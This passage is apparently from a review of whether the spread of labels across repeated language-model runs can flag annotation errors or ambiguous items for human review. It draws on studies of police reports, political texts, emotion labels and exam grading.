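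The test is harsher than most annotation projects would need. A model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong, but it counts as ignorant here because its answers don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this problem by accepting any valid answer. One question asks for the most common rock in the earth's crust, which is granite on the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. They still found that uncertainty measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On ambiguous ones, error rates were about the same whether semantic entropy was high or low. Adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction.

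Entropy may be a poor guide to error on such questions, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues' results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that it is also poor at finding the ambiguous ones. Semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUC of 0.54 on one dataset, 0.50 on another and 0.56 on a third. The model's internal activations did better on the first dataset, at 0.71 to 0.73, but were not much better than chance on the other two.

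Entropy can also miss ambiguity when an item supports several interpretations but the model settles on one, which keeps entropy low. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse". By the same reasoning about rewards, post-training makes it more likely. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating ambiguity by generating plausible interpretations of the question instead of using answers, which also reflect what the model knows. In an annotation project, this would mean asking the model for the different ways to read a text under the codebook before asking for a label.

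## Comparison with an agreed human label: Boston police reports

Relins and colleagues based their routing proposal on one comparison. They had language models label each police report ten times and found that label entropy was higher where the majority label differed from a human reference label. They did not test the routing, but their published figures allow a rough estimate of how much reading it would save and how many cases it would miss.

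### Reports, codebook and prompts

The reports are short notes by Boston officers about encounters with the public. Relins and colleagues removed duplicates and very short notes, which left 32,218 notes from 2015 to 2023 with a median length of 81 words. The notes are full of police shorthand, and officers don't write them to document anyone's health or housing. In one, a man pacing a street asks for directions to the train, then says he hoped to meet a girl for drinks, and adds that he is in Alcoholics Anonymous. A coder has to decide whether this indicates alcohol dependence.

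The codebook covers mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness, and each report gets a positive, inconclusive or negative label for each of the four. Under the homelessness rules, carrying a tent or sleeping bag in public is positive, sleeping in a car is inconclusive, and begging with no other evidence is negative.

Relins and colleagues tested two open models from Meta, Llama 8B and Llama 70B (8 and 70 billion parameters), and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The "codebook" prompt quoted the definitions word for word. The "custom" prompt contained instructions that the team had revised repeatedly after looking at the models' mistakes on other reports. Both prompts required brief notes with quotations before the label. The team ran the Llama models with both prompts and GPT-4o with only the codebook prompt, making five configurations. If no label had a majority in the ten runs,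 the team recorded the item as inconclusive.

### The 500 reports and their human labels

The team first ran the Llama configurations on 4,000 randomly chosen reports. Llama 70B with the custom prompt, which they expected to be the most accurate, labelled 87% to 96% of the reports negative, depending on the vulnerability. It labelled only 15 reports positive for alcohol dependence, so a random sample of 500 would have contained about two such reports.

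They therefore used this configuration's labels to choose 500 reports for human coding. They took 100 negative reports and, for each vulnerability, about 50 positive and 50 inconclusive ones, with extra inconclusive reports to make up for the missing alcohol positives. This gave them enough positives to study, but the sample depends on one model's labels. If Llama 70B consistently failed to flag some kind of case, those reports could enter the sample only as negatives or because the model had flagged them for another vulnerability.

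Two people with no experience of this kind of coding then labelled the 500 reports independently, and the research team settled their disagreements. The coders disagreed on 9.8% of reports for mental ill health, 10% for homelessness, 11% for alcohol dependence and 23.6% for substance misuse.

According to the preprint by Relins and colleagues, non-experts were used because their labels would resemble those of police administrative staff. The published version says that experts' prior knowledge might lead them to depart from the written definitions. Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting reference labels don't show what a specialist would have decided. The people who settled the disagreements had also written the codebook and the custom prompts, so on the hardest reports the reference labels may favour the reading that those prompts encourage.

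A mismatch can come from human mistakes, ambiguity, or the way a study builds its reference. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compares six models with official records of fatal road crashes. The official coders used the full crash report, but the models saw only the narrative, so the study does not treat a mismatch as a model error. The Boston coders read the same text as the models, but Relins and colleagues accept that a larger group of people might also have disagreed about some of the mismatched reports.

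### Entropy where the model and the humans disagreed

Average label entropy was lower for reports where the majority label matched the human label than for reports where it didn't. This held in all five configurations and separately for positive, inconclusive and negative labels. The gap was wider for larger models and for custom prompts.

Comparing cases separately within each label is important because negative labels had the lowest entropy and matched the human labels most often, while inconclusive labels had the highest entropy and matched least often. Pooling the labels would therefore produce a gap even if entropy were unrelated to disagreement within any one label. Since the gap remained within each label, entropy seems to contain some information that the label alone does not.

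It is harder to tell how well entropy picks out the disagreements. Relins and colleagues show the average entropies only in a bar chart and give no AUC, and the same difference in averages can mean that a reviewer sees all of the disagreements or only some. Suppose a model matches the humans on 90 reports, all with zero entropy, and disagrees on ten. If each of the ten has a 9–1 split, their average entropy is 0.47 bits, the AUC is 1, and routing every split item to a reviewer catches all ten. If five have a 6–4 split and five are unanimous, the average is almost the same, 0.49 bits, but the AUC is 0.75 and routing every split item misses half of the disagreements. The data and code are public, so anyone could work out which case is closer to the Boston results.

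### Reports with ten identical labels

When GPT-4o returned "negative" in all ten runs for mental ill health, the human label was always negative too. Unanimous negatives matched the human label 98.9% of the time for homelessness, 99% for alcohol dependence and 99.2% for substance misuse. These unanimous negatives made up between 49% and 63% of the sample.

That is between 245 and 315 reports for each vulnerability, so the percentages mean no mismatches for mental ill health, about three each for homelessness and alcohol dependence, and about two for substance misuse. With so few mismatches, the rates are imprecise. For three mismatches in 275 labels, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is nearly 3%. The custom prompts gave similar results for the Llama models. Unanimous negatives matched the human label in 98–100% of cases for the 70B model and 95–99% for the 8B model.

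Unanimous positive labels were less reliable. GPT-4o gave them to 56 reports (11.2%) for homelessness, and 91% of these matched the human label. For substance misuse, it gave them to 30 reports, and 90% matched.

For substance misuse, these figures allow a partial count of disagreements. If a reviewer read every report except the unanimous positives and negatives, they would miss about five disagreements, about two among the negatives and three among the positives. They would see at least 48, because GPT-4o gave an inconclusive majority label to 48 reports that the humans had labelled negative. That is a good result for this sample, but the reviewer would have to read between 31% and 45% of the reports. The rule also uses the label as well as the entropy, because it sends unanimous inconclusive reports to the reviewer too.

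On other data, label entropy can be no help in routing cases. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), models coded interview transcripts seven times each, and two specialists in humanitarian needs assessment supplied the reference labels. The best models gave the same code in every run, yet they matched the specialists in only 87% to 93% of cases. The study presents this consistency as a strength, which is fair if the aim is a repeatable procedure. But label entropy was zero throughout, so a router could not use it to identify any of the 7% to 13% of cases where the models and specialists disagreed.

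### High agreement on a common label

A match rate of 99% is less impressive when most items have the same label. Relins and colleagues estimate that about 85–90% of their examples are negative, so someone who labelled every example negative without reading it would match the humans that often.

GPT-4o's unanimous negatives did much better, with about 1% mismatches instead of 10–15%. But unanimity explains only part of this agreement, because negative majority labels in every configuration matched the human labels more than 90% of the time, whether or not the ten runs agreed. Using repeated classification to select unanimous negatives raises the match rate from that figure to about 99%, at ten times the cost of a single run.

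A follow-up study shows how little high agreement on a common label can mean. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a model label 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. Control room operators had already flagged some of the incidents for alcohol dependence and other concerns. Relins and Birks decided that these flags were not a usable reference because many flagged incidents were prank calls, dropped calls or traffic incidents with nothing relevant in the text, while some unflagged ones named a mental health condition or described visible intoxication.

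The model and the operators mostly picked out different incidents, but they agreed on nearly all the negatives. Where the model found no evidence of alcohol dependence, the operators had attached no alcohol flag in 98.9% of cases. For substance misuse, the figure was 99.6%. Agreement is this high because the flags are rare, since 97.2% of all incidents had no alcohol flag and 98.9% had no drug flag.

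The objection is weaker for the Boston reports because their reference labels are much better than those flags and the sample contains more positives. It still means that the match rate for negatives needs to be read alongside the number of real cases the model misses.

### The "inconclusive" label

A report's "inconclusive" label can mean that its evidence is inconclusive or that the model's labels varied between runs. The codebook gives sleeping in a car as an example of inconclusive evidence of homelessness, so a model that labels such a report "inconclusive" in all ten runs is applying the rule correctly, and the label entropy is zero. If a report instead gets five positive and five negative labels, the entropy is 1 bit. The team also recorded such a report as inconclusive because no label had a majority, even though no run had returned "inconclusive".

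As Relins and colleagues acknowledge, the high entropy of inconclusive labels is partly a result of this rule. When no label has more than half of the votes, the entropy is at least 1 bit. The rule may also widen the entropy gap between matches and mismatches within the inconclusive label, because reports that became inconclusive by default probably match the human label less often than reports that the model itself classified as inconclusive. The gaps for positive and negative labels are therefore cleaner evidence.

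A middle category can also reduce entropy without making the model more accurate. With only "homeless" and "not homeless" as choices for the person in the car, the runs might split evenly, but with a third choice they can all give that label. Even when GPT-4o gave an inconclusive label in all ten runs, it rarely matched the humans more than 70–80% of the time. A router that used only entropy would accept those labels, and at least a fifth of them would usually be mismatches.

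Relins and colleagues recommend that humans check all inconclusive labels, however consistent they are. This seems right, and it means that a codebook with an inconclusive category needs a rule that sends every case with that label to review. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* uses a related approach. Its main measure is agreement with the official coding, but it separately reports how often a model declines to assign a code and how well the model agrees on the cases it does code.

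### Review load and missed cases

The sample of 500 can't show how much reading a police force would save in practice by routing reports, because the team deliberately filled it with difficult ones. The 4,000 random reports are a better guide, and Relins and colleagues give the share of them with ten negative labels in an appendix. If a police force accepted only those labels, it would send the following share of reports to a reviewer.

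| Vulnerability | Llama 8B, codebook | Llama 70B, codebook | Llama 8B, custom | Llama 70B, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 85% | 30% | 12% | 7% |
| Substance misuse | 87% | 35% | 19% | 17% |
| Alcohol dependence | 88% | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Homelessness | 86% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The prompt has an enormous effect. With the codebook prompt, Llama 8B would send at least 85% of the reports to a reviewer, which would save hardly any work. With the custom prompt, the same model would send 9–19%. The reports are the same in both cases, so the share of unstable items can't be a property of the reports alone. (GPT-4o is missing from the table because running it on all 4,000 would have cost too much.)

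For Llama 70B with the custom prompt, 1,880 of the 16,000 decisions across the four vulnerabilities need review, or about 12%. A report needs review if the model is unstable on even one vulnerability, so the share of reports to review is higher. It is between 17%, if the unstable decisions overlap as much as possible, and 47%, if they never overlap. Labelling the whole archive this way would take about 1.3 million model calls.

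Of the 1,880 decisions flagged for review, 1,271 have an inconclusive or positive majority label. A simpler rule that sends a reviewer everything the model doesn't label negative would also flag these. The other 609, about a third, have a negative majority label but at least one run that gave a different label, so only repeated classification can identify them. Relins and colleagues don't report how often the humans disagreed with the model on these cases.

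The number of missed cases depends on the mismatch rate among the accepted negatives. For this configuration the rate was between 0% and 2% in the human-coded sample, so 1% is a reasonable guess. For alcohol dependence, the model would accept 3,766 of the 4,000 reports as negative, and 1% of those is about 38 missed cases. Its majority labels are positive for 15 reports and inconclusive for 139. If a reviewer confirmed all 154, the missed cases would be about a fifth of all positive cases, and the share would be larger if the reviewer rejected many of the inconclusive ones.

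That estimate may be too pessimistic. Many of the negatives in the sample of 500 came from reports that the model had flagged for some other vulnerability, and the people in those reports may be more likely to have several problems. Only 100 reports entered the sample as negatives, and even if none of them contained a missed case, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Anyone using such a filter would need to check a random sample of the accepted reports (discussed in "Setting a threshold and checking the cases nobody reviews").

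### What an expert would have added

The Boston study did not measure what happens when an expert reviews the uncertain reports. Such review does not always help. In the study by Kang and colleagues, a technician reviewed the high-entropy sleep recordings, and average agreement with the reference did not improve. The Boston reference labels would also be a poor test of expert review, because if an addiction specialist overruled the two coders, the specialist's label would count as a mismatch.

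Relins and colleagues also warn that experts may notice subtle signs that both the non-experts and the models miss. In those cases the model returns "negative" ten times, the coders agree, and the report counts as a success. The 99% match rate therefore doesn't measure how many cases a specialist would find among the accepted reports.

Abrams and Choi's *Prose and Cons* used a more expert reference, 41,332 police stops that lawyers had coded as legal or illegal. GPT-4.1, trained on this task, was over 90% accurate overall and 95% accurate on the 85% of stops about which it was most confident. The signal was the model's confidence, so the result doesn't test label entropy, but it does show that a good signal can miss many errors. The 5% error rate on the confident stops amounts to errors on 4.25% of all stops. Since the total error rate is below 10%, more than 40% of all errors were in stops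 that a reviewer would skip.

A model with low entropy could also be consistently biased, for instance by always overlooking signs of mental illness in one group. Relins and colleagues tested for this separately by having GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 reports with 15 combinations of race and sex, leaving the rest unchanged. Few of the differences in labelling were statistically significant, and the largest was 5.4 percentage points, for one group in one configuration. Some of the significant differences were between reports that stated a race and reports that didn't. These results are fairly reassuring for the characteristics they tested.

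### The follow-up on British incident logs

Relins and Birks tested the approach under harder conditions on the British logs, which were too sensitive to leave a secure computer. They therefore used a Llama 8B model they had trained on 10,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini made from the Boston reports. They cut long logs into segments of up to 400 words and classified each segment five times at temperature 0.7, on a scale of no, weak, moderate and strong evidence.

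The model applied this scale consistently only when it found no evidence. Otherwise its labels varied a lot between runs, sometimes from no evidence to strong evidence for the same text. Relins and Birks therefore reduced the scale to three categories based on the votes. "No evidence" required at least three votes for none and fewer than two for strong. "Strong evidence" required the reverse. Everything else became "uncertain", including segments with five identical votes for weak evidence, which have zero entropy. As in Boston, the middle category combined items the model labeled inconsistently with items it consistently gave a middle label.

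One reviewer then checked 250 segments. The table shows how many labels the reviewer agreed with.

| Vulnerability | No evidence | Uncertain | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

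The reviewer again agreed with nearly all the negative labels (98.9% overall), but with only 24% of the uncertain labels, which accounted for 164 of the 190 corrections in the sample. This gives some support to routing, since most corrections were in the group that a router would send for review. However, the sample included many uncertain segments by design, and Relins and Birks don't report corrections by level of agreement between runs. The reviewer also judged each segment against the model's label instead of coding it from scratch, which may have raised the agreement.

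The model failed most clearly on substance misuse. The reviewer rejected or downgraded 18 of the 34 strong labels, even though most of the five runs had agreed on each one. The model repeatedly treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem and confused alcohol with illegal drugs. Llama 8B had also confused the two in Boston, where it sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to count alcohol. Among the uncertain labels, the model often took a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness and a hospital visit as a sign of mental illness.

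These errors greatly inflated the totals. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but when Relins and Birks used the review to correct for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%. For homelessness, it fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. They stress that nobody could have detected the problem from the model's output alone.

Mental ill health was the exception because the model also missed cases of it. The reviewer found evidence in five of the 131 segments that the model had labelled as having none. At the same rate, about 80 of the 2,101 incidents with that label would contain evidence of mental ill health, compared with a corrected total of 682 in the whole dataset.

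Relins and Birks conclude that the method can support population estimates after human review and statistical correction. They argue strongly against using the labels to flag or prioritise individual cases, even when the labels combine several runs. This is more cautious than the 2025 suggestion that uncertainty could be used to pick out cases for experts, although Relins and colleagues had already warned against using the models for individual decisions without human oversight. A missed case changes a prevalence estimate only slightly, and a sample of human labels can correct for it, but that correction doesn't identify which person the model missed.

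## Comparison with disagreement among human coders: political texts and exam answers

Relins and colleagues resolved their coders' disagreements before comparing the labels with the model's. That gives one human label per report but doesn't record which reports people found hard. Other studies keep every coder's label and check whether a model's labels vary most on the items the coders disagreed about. This tests whether label entropy can identify ambiguous items, but it doesn't test whether entropy can identify errors.

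### Ten runs on texts that split three coders

Nakamura and colleagues took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes-or-no category from each, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's corpus. The tasks include deciding whether a campaign message attacks the opponent and whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. The three authors, all PhD students with training in political science, independently labelled all 1,400 texts using the same written instructions as the models. They disagreed on 395 texts, or 28%.

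For the repeated-run test, seven open models labelled each text ten times at temperature 1. Nakamura and colleagues call a text unstable if its label changed at least once, meaning its label entropy was above zero. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is the share of unstable texts on which the human coders would also disagree, assuming they disagree on a quarter of all texts.

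| Model | Unstable, humans split | Unstable, humans agree | Unstable texts that split humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6% | 11.2% | 55% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 30.8% | 13.1% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.0% | 1.0% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.0% | 11.9% | 30% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 3.3% | 2.1% | 34% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 2.0% | 0.9% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9% | 2.0% | 24% |

In a project with 1,000 texts, 250 of which would split human coders, GPT-OSS-20B would flag about 186 texts. About 102 of those would be real splits, more than twice the 46 or so expected in a random selection of the same size. The model would give the other 148 splits the same label all ten times, so they would never reach a reviewer. Qwen2.5-14B's flags are right more often, but it would flag only 22 or 23 texts and miss 235 of the 250 splits.

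Only the first three models in the table show a statistically significant difference. Among the rest, Mistral 7B changes its labels fairly often, but almost as often on texts the human coders found easy as on texts they disagreed about. The Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever change a label, so their runs vary too little to signal much disagreement. Gemma 3-27B agreed with the human coders about as well as other recent models did, yet its ten runs would reveal one in fifty of the texts that the coders disagreed about.

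These unanimous texts also limit how well a finer measure could do. The formula given earlier for unanimous errors, applied to split texts instead, caps the AUC of label entropy at 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.61 for LLaMA 3.1-8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The gap may also be smaller within a single project, because the 14 tasks differ so much in difficulty. Nakamura and colleagues measure human agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

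$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement, and $D_e$ is the rate expected if the same labels were assigned to texts at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose 90% of all labels are "no". Two labels drawn at random then differ 18% of the time, so coders who disagree on 15% of texts have an alpha of only 0.17.

Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning, where the three coders disagreed on 2 of 100 texts, to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they disagreed on 70. One difficulty with emotive rhetoric was deciding whether ordinary parliamentary courtesies count, such as a minister thanking a colleague for running "such an effective campaign". The models' labels were also generally less stable in the harder tasks. Because the published comparison pools all 14 tasks, part of the gap in the table may come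 from models being unstable on emotive rhetoric in general. A researcher working with one codebook instead needs a signal that picks out the hard texts within that task.

### Entropy of emotion labels

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared the entropy of models' labels with the entropy of human labels. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with emotions from a list of 28 categories. Each of four models produced 40 responses per comment, ten at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.

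The two entropies were weakly correlated, with Spearman coefficients between 0.20 and 0.24 for every model. For two comments chosen at random, the one with more human disagreement would have the higher label entropy about 57% of the time (assuming roughly bell-shaped data), compared with 50% by chance. The ten runs at temperature 1 gave correlations of 0.20 to 0.21 on their own, so the extra runs added little.

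Labels from three to five people give only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion on a comment, and this noise lowers the correlation. But RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on human labels from the same collection, reached a correlation of 0.47 on the same comments. The human labels therefore contain a good deal of predictable disagreement that the four larger models' entropies did not capture.

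A quarter of the sampled comments had full human agreement, and in another quarter no two people chose the same label. These groups make up only 14% and 6% of the full collection. Including more extreme cases tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation for ordinary comments is likely to be even lower.

Inoshita and colleagues don't treat repeated sampling as a simulation of human disagreement. People read a comment differently because of their backgrounds and what they assume about the context. A sarcastic remark might amuse one reader and annoy another, but a model can label it as annoyance every time. The models' labels agreed most closely with the human labels for emotions that people usually express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and least for vaguer ones, such as approval and realization.

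### Entropy of explanations in exam grading

In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) used the semantic entropy of a model's rationales as a signal in school grading. They took 2,750 student answers to ten exam questions, each answer scored by two human graders. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six rationales of up to 30 words at temperature 1. GPT-4 also grouped the rationales by meaning for the entropy calculation.

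This measure differs from label entropy because a model can give six different reasons for the same score. In a reading-comprehension task about koalas and pandas, one rationale was that the student made no comparison with pythons, another was that the student mentioned diets without contrasting them, and a third was that the student failed to explain any similarity or difference. The entropy was high, at 1.33, even though the three rationales describe much the same fault and the two graders had given the answer the same score.

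Across all answers, this entropy had a correlation of 0.17 with the gap between the two graders' scores and an AUC of 0.598 for identifying answers with a large gap. Average entropy rose with disagreement, from 0.42 for small gaps to 0.58 for medium ones and 0.84 for large ones, but only 63 answers had a large gap.

The result depends heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Answers | Correlation with grader disagreement |
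|---|---|---|
| Biology | 550 | 0.22 |
| English | 825 | 0.21 |
| English Language Arts | 550 | 0.01 |
| Science | 825 | 0.00 |

In Science and English Language Arts, which make up half of the answers, entropy was unrelated to grader disagreement. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the signal works better where the rubric is open to interpretation. That would explain the result for Science but not for English Language Arts, which seems at least as open to interpretation as Biology. The average of the four correlations, weighted by the number of answers, is about 0.11, so the overall figure of 0.17 probably partly reflects differences between subjects. Those differences don't help a teacher who is grading one set of answers to one question.

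Iyer and colleagues also describe an answer about an experiment with plastics where the graders disagreed but the entropy was zero. All six rationales made the same point, that the student had identified the stretchiest plastic and suggested no improvements. The graders evidently disagreed about how much credit this deserved, which couldn't be seen from similar summaries of the answer.

Iyer and colleagues did not compare their measure with the spread of the scores, which would have taken less computation and been closer to label entropy. In the grading study by Li and colleagues, entropy over grades identified wrong grades better than measures based on the wording of the reasons, so the simpler measure might have done better here too. Iyer and colleagues also propose a review policy that combines entropy with the disagreement between two human graders, but a school that already has two human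 scores for every answer has little need for it.

### Asking a model to predict the split

A researcher looking for items that people disagree on can also ask the model to predict how human labels will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with repeated sampling in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They used five yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech, three groups of emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, with at least four human labels per item.

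In one condition, the model estimated the share $p$ of annotators who would answer yes. In the other, it named the most likely human label ten times, and Ni and colleagues used the share of yes answers as $p$. For both, they computed the variance $p(1-p)$, which is half the Gini impurity, and correlated it with the variance of the human labels. They made 120 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts.

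The stated share gave the higher correlation in 95% of them. With Qwen2.5-32B on hate speech, for example, the correlation was 0.46 for the stated share and 0.14 for ten samples, even though sampling required ten times as many calls. Averaged over five sizes of chat model, the correlations for stated shares ranged from only about 0.10 on ambiguous emotions to 0.36 on hate speech.

The prompts put sampling at a disadvantage because they asked for the label that most annotators would choose. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, the correct answer is "hateful" every time, so the entropy should be zero. Ni and colleagues use a similar example to argue that calibration and the prediction of disagreement are separate abilities. Repeated sampling was better than the stated share at finding the majority label in about 70% of comparisons.

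An ordinary annotation prompt asks for the model's own label instead, so the gap might be smaller there. But as described earlier, post-training also pushes a model towards always returning its most likely label.

Asking ordinary chat models to reason before predicting the share usually improved the prediction. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse on items that strongly divided people, where the chat models' predictions were closer to the human shares in 82% of comparisons. Making the reinforcement-trained models reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reinforcement-trained models mostly relied on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way, while those from the chat models discussed how people with different backgrounds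 might react.

Newer models can also produce a useful signal in one call by stating a probability for each label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models for these probabilities on 3,575 news sentences that five people had labelled as factual, mixed or opinion. They grouped the sentences by the entropy of the stated probabilities and computed alpha among the human coders within each group. Human agreement rose steadily as entropy fell for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but the relation was weaker and irregular for Qwen3-32B. The pattern was uneven for all three models on hate speech, although the comments with the lowest entropy always had the highest human agreement.

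Wang and Li also checked whether the probabilities add information beyond the label. Among sentences that a model labelled factual, those with a higher stated probability generally had a larger share of human votes for "factual". The same was true of opinion, but "mixed" showed no clear trend. Confidence in a middle category doesn't seem to mean the same thing as confidence in the others, as with "inconclusive" in Boston.

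A middle category can still be an informative label. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could choose "uncertain". They chose it more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. For most models, most mismatches with human labels also came from "uncertain" answers rather than opposite readings. Texts labelled "uncertain" therefore deserve review even when all ten runs agree.

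### Thirteen models, five specialists and a new codebook

Nakamura and colleagues found that variation in the labels was much more strongly related to human disagreement across 13 different models than across repeated runs of one model. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement (alpha above 0.4), the Gini impurity of the 13 labels averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven tasks, it averaged 0.085 and 0.239. Entropy increased from 0.18 to 0.55 bits in the first group of tasks and from 0.20 to 0.53 bits in the second.

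Even so, the models mostly agreed on the texts that split the humans. A Gini impurity of 0.25 is about what two dissenters among 13 models would produce. Many of these texts must therefore have had few or no dissenting models, so a review based on model votes would miss some of them too.

The relation also appeared in three other tasks where Nakamura and colleagues used detailed codebooks written by other researchers. Two of these tasks came with the original coders' individual labels, which are a better test because Nakamura and colleagues didn't produce them. In a study of nostalgia in party politics, Gini impurity across models was 0.16 where the original coders agreed and 0.30 where they disagreed. In the other task, it was 0.28 and 0.36, a difference just short of statistical significance.

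Nakamura and colleagues tested whether specialists could settle the texts on which they themselves had disagreed. They recruited five political scientists who work on the relevant topics, two for a task on climate security and three for one on World Bank policy. The specialists labelled 20 texts per task, ten with the lowest disagreement across models and ten with the highest. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

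The numbers are small, and comparing only the two extremes makes the contrast larger than it would be across a whole corpus. Even so, if a project sends an uncertain text to one specialist and records the answer as the correct label, another specialist would disagree about 40% of the time. On the texts that looked safe, models matched one another 99% of the time but matched the specialists only about 90% of the time.

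For at least one task, much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Human coders had an alpha of only about 0.27 when deciding whether advice given to American presidents during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for texts with mixed content. When the same three people recoded the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Agreement between humans and models also rose for most of the recent models, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64.

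The human improvement is hard to interpret by itself, because the coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts. The models had no such advantage, and neither did the paid online workers whom Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned to one of the two codebooks. Among these workers, Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The clearer rules therefore helped people who hadn't written them, although each codebook had only 10 to 12 workers. Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

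### What counts as an error when humans split

Nakamura and colleagues argue that contested texts may have no single right label, and they see little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models on quality alone. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) similarly describes human consensus labels as combined judgments that don't give direct access to the truth.

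Even one person may label the same text differently on different readings. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". Although the expert had invented the scheme, kappa for these labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 between the expert's own readings, which were weeks or months apart. Kappa between runs of the same model was 0.50 to 0.85. A model that never changed its labels could therefore agree with the expert's first reading of a passage but not the second.

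The figures come from a single reader, and the long gaps between readings explain part of the difference. But they show that a model can be fairly stable on material where a person is not, so low entropy is weak evidence that a text has only one reasonable interpretation. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed the contributions of 50 research papers twice. The model was again more consistent, but the study cautions that this doesn't make its assessments more accurate.

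The opposing view is that coders often split because one of them made a mistake. A coder may overlook a sentence, forget a rule or lack the background to apply it, and so miss the text's correct label. Nakamura and colleagues' coders had no training or practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases. The researchers accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more often. Such mistakes surely explain some of the 395 split texts.

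One of the main tests by Nakamura and colleagues can't separate shared ambiguity from human error. They hid one coder's labels, sorted the texts by whether the other two coders agreed, and checked how often the models matched the hidden coder. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the hidden coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% of texts where they didn't. In the other tasks, the rates were 81% and 65%. Nakamura and colleagues read these drops as a sign of shared ambiguity. But a model that always gave the right label would show a drop too, because the hidden coder is more likely to have made a mistake on texts where people often make them.

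The same figures give a rough idea of how many mismatches the dispute affects. When three coders split two to one, the average model chose the majority label about 65% of the time. Some mismatches on the apparently clear texts arose because the hidden coder was the lone dissenter. After allowing for these, the models differed from a unanimous human label on about 7% of texts in the tasks with higher agreement and 10% in the others. The average model would differ from the human majority on about 220 of the 1,400 texts, made up of about 140 on which the coders split and 80 on which all three agreed.

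"Error" may not be the right word for the 140 mismatches where the coders disagreed, since the majority label would change if one coder changed their mind. It is probably fair for most of the 80 where all three agreed, although three people working from the same incomplete codebook can share a misreading. Human disagreement therefore helps explain the mismatches in an important way, but more than a third of them occur where the coders agreed.

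Human raters agree closely on some tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two language models' ratings of written responses with those of nine human raters, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. When a model departs substantially from ratings like these, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the reason, so it is reasonable to call the model wrong.

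The evidence from the specialists and the rewritten codebook suggests that many of the most contested political texts are ambiguous under the original rules. For these texts, whether a label is an error depends on what the researcher meant to measure. If a researcher studying emotive rhetoric never intended to count routine thanks, a model that counts them misapplies the researcher's concept without breaking any rule in the codebook. An expert who sees such a text can do more good by adding the missing rule than by correcting the label, because the rule applies to every similar text, including those the model labeled the same way all ten times. Careful readers will still disagree about some texts after that, and for these Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results instead of forcing a choice (see "Setting a threshold and checking the cases nobody reviews").

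## Tests against known answers

With an answer key, a researcher can count errors instead of disagreements with a human coder. Most tests with answer keys use exam questions rather than codebooks. Choosing one of four options resembles choosing one of four labels, but exam questions require knowledge or calculation, while a coder can usually find the evidence in the text.

### 265,000 answers to exam questions

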